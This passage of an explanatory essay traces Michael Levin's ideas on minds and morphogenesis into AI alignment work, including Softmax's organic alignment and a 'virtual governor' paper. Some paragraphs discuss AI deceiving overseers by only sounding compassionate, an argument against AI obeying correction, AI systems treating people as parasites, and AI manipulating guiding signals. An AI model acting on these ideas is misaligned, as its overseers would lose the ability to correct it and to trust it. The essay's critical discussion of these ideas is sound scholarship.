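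Many mathematicians are Platonists about numbers, so the first step is a familiar one, but the second is more unusual. Levin's example of a changing pattern is the sentence "This sentence is false", which flips between true and false if someone evaluates it repeatedly. Belrose objected that the flipping happens in a time internal to the pattern, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the sentence is true right now. Levin thought a private sense of time was what one should expect of a mind, but said he had no full account of it. When she asked why the patterns must be able to change, he said this was his metaphysical bias, not an argument.

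*Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026) rejects the first step as well. On this view, mathematics describes the world extremely well but doesn't act on it, and the same forms turn up in different materials because the same physical constraints apply to them. Levin's reply rests partly on his definition of a cause. He counts A as a cause of B if A is the most insightful explanation of B, and adds a second test, that changing A would have changed B. The second test can't be carried out on the facts he starts from, because nobody can change the value of e. The first depends on the observer, as he accepts, so a critic who finds physical constraint the more insightful explanation could use it to reach the opposite conclusion.

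The theory is also hard to test, because if any surprising behaviour can be a pattern arriving from elsewhere, no behaviour can refute it. Levin generally answers philosophical objections by saying that such ideas "live or die by their consequences at the lab bench" and in the technology they lead to. That is a good defence of treating tissue as if it had goals, which has produced new experiments, but it supports Platonic space less well. A treatment that regrew a limb would work equally well whether the pattern came from another realm or from physical constraints.

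He has proposed one more specific test. Computing uses energy, particularly when a machine erases information. If a system did more computing than its energy use could account for, he told Belrose, the rest would have to happen somewhere else. He said his group had not shown this. The sorting lists are not an example, since the clusters in the six-number run are a by-product of the sorting and take no extra swaps. Finding such a system would be a major discovery. If nobody finds one, though, Levin could still say that the patterns arrive in some other way, so the test could support his theory more easily than it could refute it.

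He also mentions people who have normal intelligence despite having very little brain tissue. These cases make him wonder whether the brain is a "thin client", a simple terminal for processing done elsewhere. He grants that neuroscientists can fit them into the standard account by supposing brains have spare capacity.

### Language models and AI risk

Levin has become bolder in his theory than in his judgement of actual AI systems. In the first 2024 essay, he said he was not arguing that popular AI designs have anything like a human mind. That September, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, he complained that "current meager AIs" distract people from harder questions and thought it too early to place any AI on the spectrum of minds. In March 2025, he still largely agreed that existing machines are unlike life.

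In an undated conversation with Belrose, held after the sorting study, Levin called language a "red herring" and argued that what a language model says will not reveal whatever degree of mind it has. He saw no reason yet to credit these models with strong goals. In January 2026, The Tim Ferriss Show's *Dr. Michael Levin* listed "red herrings" about machine minds among its topics. In his conference summary, which cites papers from 2026, he treats AI as one more possible interface for consciousness but doesn't claim that any existing system is conscious.

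The warning about language is sensible, since these models learned to talk by imitating people, but it fits awkwardly with his persuadability spectrum. The best way to change a language model's behaviour is very often with a sentence, which would put the model near the human end of that spectrum. Levin would need to explain why being open to persuasion is evidence of mind in a person but not in a chatbot, and he didn't do so with Belrose.

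Levin has said less about AI risk. The January 2024 sorting study describes learning to predict and control the goals of newly engineered systems as probably "of existential importance to human flourishing". In his first Noema essay of that year, he concedes that some possible minds are dangerous but treats the fear of replacement mainly as a failure of imagination. He writes that the best long-term outcome he could hope for is that compassionate, creative beings who surpass him in every way supplant humanity. He wants people to stop worrying about being replaced and decide what kind of beings should replace them.

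This assumes that people will get to choose. Many who worry about AI expect that people won't, or that they will choose badly because they can't tell a compassionate successor from one that only sounds compassionate. Levin's own view of language makes that problem harder, because if what an AI says is no guide to its goals, people can't rely on its assurances of kindness.

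## Where do his ideas appear in AI research and rationalist writing?

Levin's ideas have reached people who work on AI through podcasts, papers and personal contact, some better documented than others. A podcast appearance shows only that an audience had the chance to hear him. When a writer credits him, at least one person has used something he said. A company naming him as a collaborator is stronger evidence, but such partnerships usually grow out of papers and personal contact, so they are a poor guide to the effect of his interviews.

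### Podcasts about AI

Levin spoke to an AI audience before most of the public had heard of him. In July 2019 he appeared on TWiML & AI, a machine-learning podcast, in an episode about using electrical signalling in tissue as a model for new learning software. The episode is the third interview in The Levin Lab's *Audio & Video Interviews*. Most of his other appearances before AI audiences came in 2023 or later.

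| Date | Show or organisation | Other guests | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | TWiML & AI | None | 25 min |
| February 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Irina Rish, AI researcher | 55 min |
| November 2023 | The Gradient | Adam Goldstein, later of Softmax | 57 min |
| February 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution | None | 1 h 22 min |
| September 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution | Léo Pio-Lopez, of Levin's lab | 1 h 13 min |
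| September 2024 | Machine Learning Street Talk | None | 1 h 4 min |
| March 2025 | Artificiality | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, AI researcher at Google | 1 h 10 min |
| March 2025 | The Trajectory | None | 1 h 16 min |
| September 2025 | Foresight Institute | Josh Bongard, roboticist, and Tarin Ziyaee | 45 min |

Several of the other guests already worked with Levin, so some of these episodes reflect relationships he had formed elsewhere. Bongard helped create xenobots, and Goldstein co-wrote the sorting study. Agüera y Arcas and Levin co-wrote a 2025 preprint on definitions of life, which appears in The Levin Lab's *Preprints*.

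Nathan Labenz said in *Convergent Evolution*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Levin's first appearance had become the show's most popular guest episode. He invited Levin back mainly to discuss an application of machine learning. Pio-Lopez had joined databases of genes, drugs and diseases into one network and trained a model to predict missing links. It predicted a link between melanoma, a skin cancer, and GABA, a chemical signal best known from the brain. In the lab, a drug that acts on GABA receptors made pigment cells multiply and invade other tissues.

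In his introduction, Labenz also showed interest in some of Levin's broader ideas. He picked out two of Levin's regular examples, learning in simple gene networks and humans training animals, and thought such results might inspire more adaptable AI. He also mentioned the possibility that aligning advanced AI is an incoherent aim because humans agree so little with one another. But the chapters on digital life and diverse intelligence take up only about ten of the episode's 73 minutes.

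In that episode, Levin himself used the word "aligned" about cells that build an organ together. He said that in cancer, cells disconnect from their shared network and go back to single-cell goals, such as eating as much as they can. Alignment researchers could easily see their own problem in this description.

Levin has few documented links to AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could suffer and what people would owe them, and most are conversations. In November 2024 he talked for an hour and 47 minutes with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that might create artificial suffering. On the Soft Robotics Podcast the year before, he discussed whether artificial systems can be sentient. People concerned with AI suffering evidently want to talk to him, but these conversations don't show that they have used his ideas in their proposals.

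### Similar ideas without a stated debt

Some alignment writing resembles Levin's ideas but can't be shown to draw on them. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a series of short posts, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning they apply to small and large agents alike. Levin believes much the same about cells and bodies, but Ngo's evidence comes from economics, sociology and politics, where people have long treated firms and states as agents.

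A more suggestive case is David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who led a British government programme that sought mathematical guarantees of AI safety. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he announced in April 2026 that he had turned to an approach he calls "Bodhisattva as an Alignment Target". In Buddhism, a bodhisattva seeks awakening for the benefit of all beings. Levin took part in a 2023 workshop called "Building Bodhisattvas" and co-wrote a 2025 preprint on superintelligence and "a Bodhisattva Project". The shared word is striking, but both men could have taken it from Buddhism.

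### Stated debts on LessWrong

LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members write about clear reasoning and the risks of AI. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who posts there, says one of his essays on the future of AI came from several scientific papers and a conversation between Levin and the AI researcher Joscha Bach. The nearly two-hour conversation appeared on Theories of Everything in November 2022.

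Leventov takes from Levin the idea that every level of a living thing, from its smallest parts upwards, "knows what to do", and concludes that each level can count as an intelligence and an agent. He also adopts Levin's gradual, experimental approach to judging minds and reproduces Levin's diagram of the persuadability spectrum. He connects these ideas to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, under which almost anything can be called an agent.

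That last step makes the idea less useful for alignment. If almost everything is an agent, people learn very little about whether an AI system has dangerous goals from hearing that it is one. Levin's spectrum is more helpful because different systems can fall at different points on it.

Leventov says the podcast contributed to the essay. But he took the diagram and the idea of persuadability from Levin's 2022 paper on TAME, and he deliberately did not separate other people's ideas from his own additions, so it is impossible to tell how different the essay would have been if he had only read the papers.

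In January 2024 Leventov posted a similar essay that applied morphogenesis and related ideas to economic institutions. It attracted little interest, receiving eight points from readers' votes and no comments, while his August 2023 post about AI romantic partners had drawn 76 comments.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, said he enjoys biology but had not found Levin's work relevant or useful for what he was doing. He was replying to a LessWrong reader who had asked about Levin's work on agency and morphogenesis, and how it might affect scenarios in which many powerful AI systems compete. Byrnes said he thinks about groups using ordinary concepts such as incentives, competition, bureaucracy and social norms, and doubts that anyone needs a grand framework. He added that perhaps he didn't know what he was missing.

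Byrnes said he was answering without giving reasons, so his reply isn't a refutation. But it does set a fair test for a theory of agents at every scale, which is whether alignment researchers can learn something from it that they could not have worked out from familiar ideas about incentives and coordination.

### Softmax and organic alignment

Levin's closest tie to alignment research is through Softmax, a San Francisco company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Shear co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and was briefly chief executive of OpenAI in 2023. When Softmax introduced itself in 2025, it listed Levin on its website as a collaborator, along with ten other people and a research centre. At least two of the ten, Chris Fields and Dalton Sakthivadivel, have written papers with him.

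The philosophy festival HowTheLightGetsIn describes Goldstein as Softmax's chairman and head of research. After the sorting study, he and Levin co-wrote a 2024 preprint about learning in models of gene networks. A third joint study, from 2025, uses the prisoner's dilemma to study how cells came to form bodies. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Goldstein had been Levin's co-author for more than a year when Softmax appeared, so Levin's ideas could reach the company through their work together, though Goldstein may first have come across him in a talk or a podcast.

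Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines alignment in terms of shared goals. Organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on one another also adopt the group's flourishing as a goal. In the body, Softmax's main example, liver and muscle cells do different work from day to day but share the goal of keeping the organism well. The organism also has goals that are more than the sum of the cells' goals.

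This closely resembles Levin's account of how cells combine their cognitive light cones. Biologists were studying the origin of multicellular life long before him, but describing it as the growth of a new self with larger goals is characteristic of his work. In *Research that inspires us*, Softmax also attributes beliefs to cells and asks whether usefully modelling an agent as having beliefs differs from the agent really having them, a question TAME also raises.

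Softmax contrasts its approach with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. The company argues that this works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes more intelligent, so control would become less reliable as people need it more. Softmax plans to start with simple simulated worlds, in which agents learn by trial and error to align in small groups. Successful groups would form larger agents, which would then learn to align with one another. This process would repeat until the agents could join people in the same way.

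The comparison with the body leaves out much of why cells cooperate. Cells in one body have nearly identical DNA, so a cell that helps the body usually helps copies of its own genes. People and AI systems have no such shared interest. Damaged cells also destroy themselves when they receive certain signals, and immune cells kill others. A person invited to join a larger whole with more powerful AI systems would want to know whether that whole might treat people the way a body treats its cells.

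### How readers responded

A researcher whose work Softmax had funded introduced Softmax to LessWrong in *Alignment first, intelligence later*. The essay criticises AI companies for building intelligence first and trying to steer it afterwards. For its biology, it cites Levin's 2022 paper rather than an interview, and it says cells, tissues and organs "know" their roles.

Several commenters on *Alignment first, intelligence later* at the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research, were sceptical. One wanted AI that accepts correction and follows a precise specification, and could not see how training agents in simulated worlds would produce it. A respondent from Softmax's side agreed that it would not and said this was intentional. The respondent argued that any fixed specification of goodness is only a model and will fail in sufficiently unfamiliar circumstances, and that an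 AI that simply obeys people will eventually carry out a bad or badly worded order. In the respondent's view, the only safe AI would be one that sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to care about it.

This is a reasonable criticism of fixed rules, but it applies to organic alignment too. An AI would learn to care about a group under particular conditions, and its care may also fail when those conditions change.

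Another reader pointed out that human groups align organically and have still produced leaders like Stalin and Mao. The same reader worried that AI systems aligned with one another might come to see people as parasites on the larger whole, and could find nothing by Softmax that addressed either danger. Cancer is a biological parallel to the first objection. The second is more serious, because it could come true if organic alignment succeeded among AI systems but excluded people. A third reader asked in what sense living things stay aligned as they grow, which the essay had claimed without much explanation.

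### What Softmax has built

Softmax has mostly built games. Its Alignment League Benchmark is meant to measure how well AI agents cooperate with one another and with people. In spring 2026, the benchmark's software package, *CoGames*, offered one benchmark game, Cogs vs Clips. Agents on a team must learn shared conventions, and they receive a collective score, which Softmax says makes cooperation essential.

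The collective score also limits what the game can show. Organic alignment is supposed to explain how agents come to adopt a common goal, but here the designers supply one through the score. A high score would show that agents coordinate well, but not whether they would care about the group without a reward.

By October 2026, Softmax offered multiplayer games in which people enter their coding agents in ranked leagues. People can also publish their own games, which Softmax calls "coworlds". The games belong to the early part of the 2025 plan, before groups of agents become larger agents and align with people. The company still describes organic alignment as its mission. Softmax's *Writing* has eight entries, including the mission statement, a reading list, an April 2026 piece about teaching AI to "supercooperate", and an October survey of the alignment field by Bloomin and Shear.

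Softmax also uses podcasts. Its *Media* page lists five talks and interviews between July 2025 and January 2026, including an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, which had already hosted Levin twice. Listeners who have never heard of Levin can now hear Shear present cells as a model for AI alignment.

### Aligned to what?

Levin also writes for AI researchers himself. His lab's preprints include a 2024 paper that treats diffusion models, the systems behind many image generators, as evolutionary algorithms. He also co-wrote papers on whether everyday chatbots contribute to psychosis and on language models as a "cognitive virus". He turned to alignment in *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026), which draws on the way bodies keep themselves stable to address externalities, the costs that one party's actions impose on others. Papers from his own lab aren't evidence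 that alignment researchers are interested in his work.

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, which the same three authors posted in July 2026, argues that when nobody is in charge of a system, its parts are aligned to a "virtual governor", a goal that exists only in the way the parts signal and respond to one another.

A power grid is their clearest example. When people use more electricity than the generators supply, the frequency of the current falls. Each generator responds by producing more, without information about total demand or the other generators' output, and the grid returns to balance. The frequency converts a problem for the whole grid into a signal that each generator can act on. No single machine contains the goal of matching supply to demand, but changing the signals or the responses would change what the grid does. Prices play the same role in an economy, as do voltage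 patterns among the cells of an embryo.

Lyons and his co-authors argue that if the parts of a decentralised system don't represent the common goal, the system can align only if those parts respond to some sign that the whole has gone wrong, because otherwise they cannot reliably correct it. The argument is convincing for systems that correct their own errors, but some of the other examples fit badly. One is the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere, which lies where there is no matter. It is useful for predicting how the sphere will move, but the sphere has no agents and sends no signals.

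They also compare the governor to the "dictator" in a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule that combines people's rankings and meets a few reasonable conditions must always follow one person's preferences. The theorem gives the idea of a virtual governor little support, because Arrow's dictator is one of the voters, while a virtual governor is not one of the parts.

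Softmax wants AI systems to care about the whole, while the virtual governor theory requires only that the parts respond to signals out of self-interest. If AI systems never came to care about people, the right incentives might therefore still make them behave well. But unlike a generator, which cannot fake the frequency of the grid, a capable AI may learn to manipulate the signals meant to guide it.
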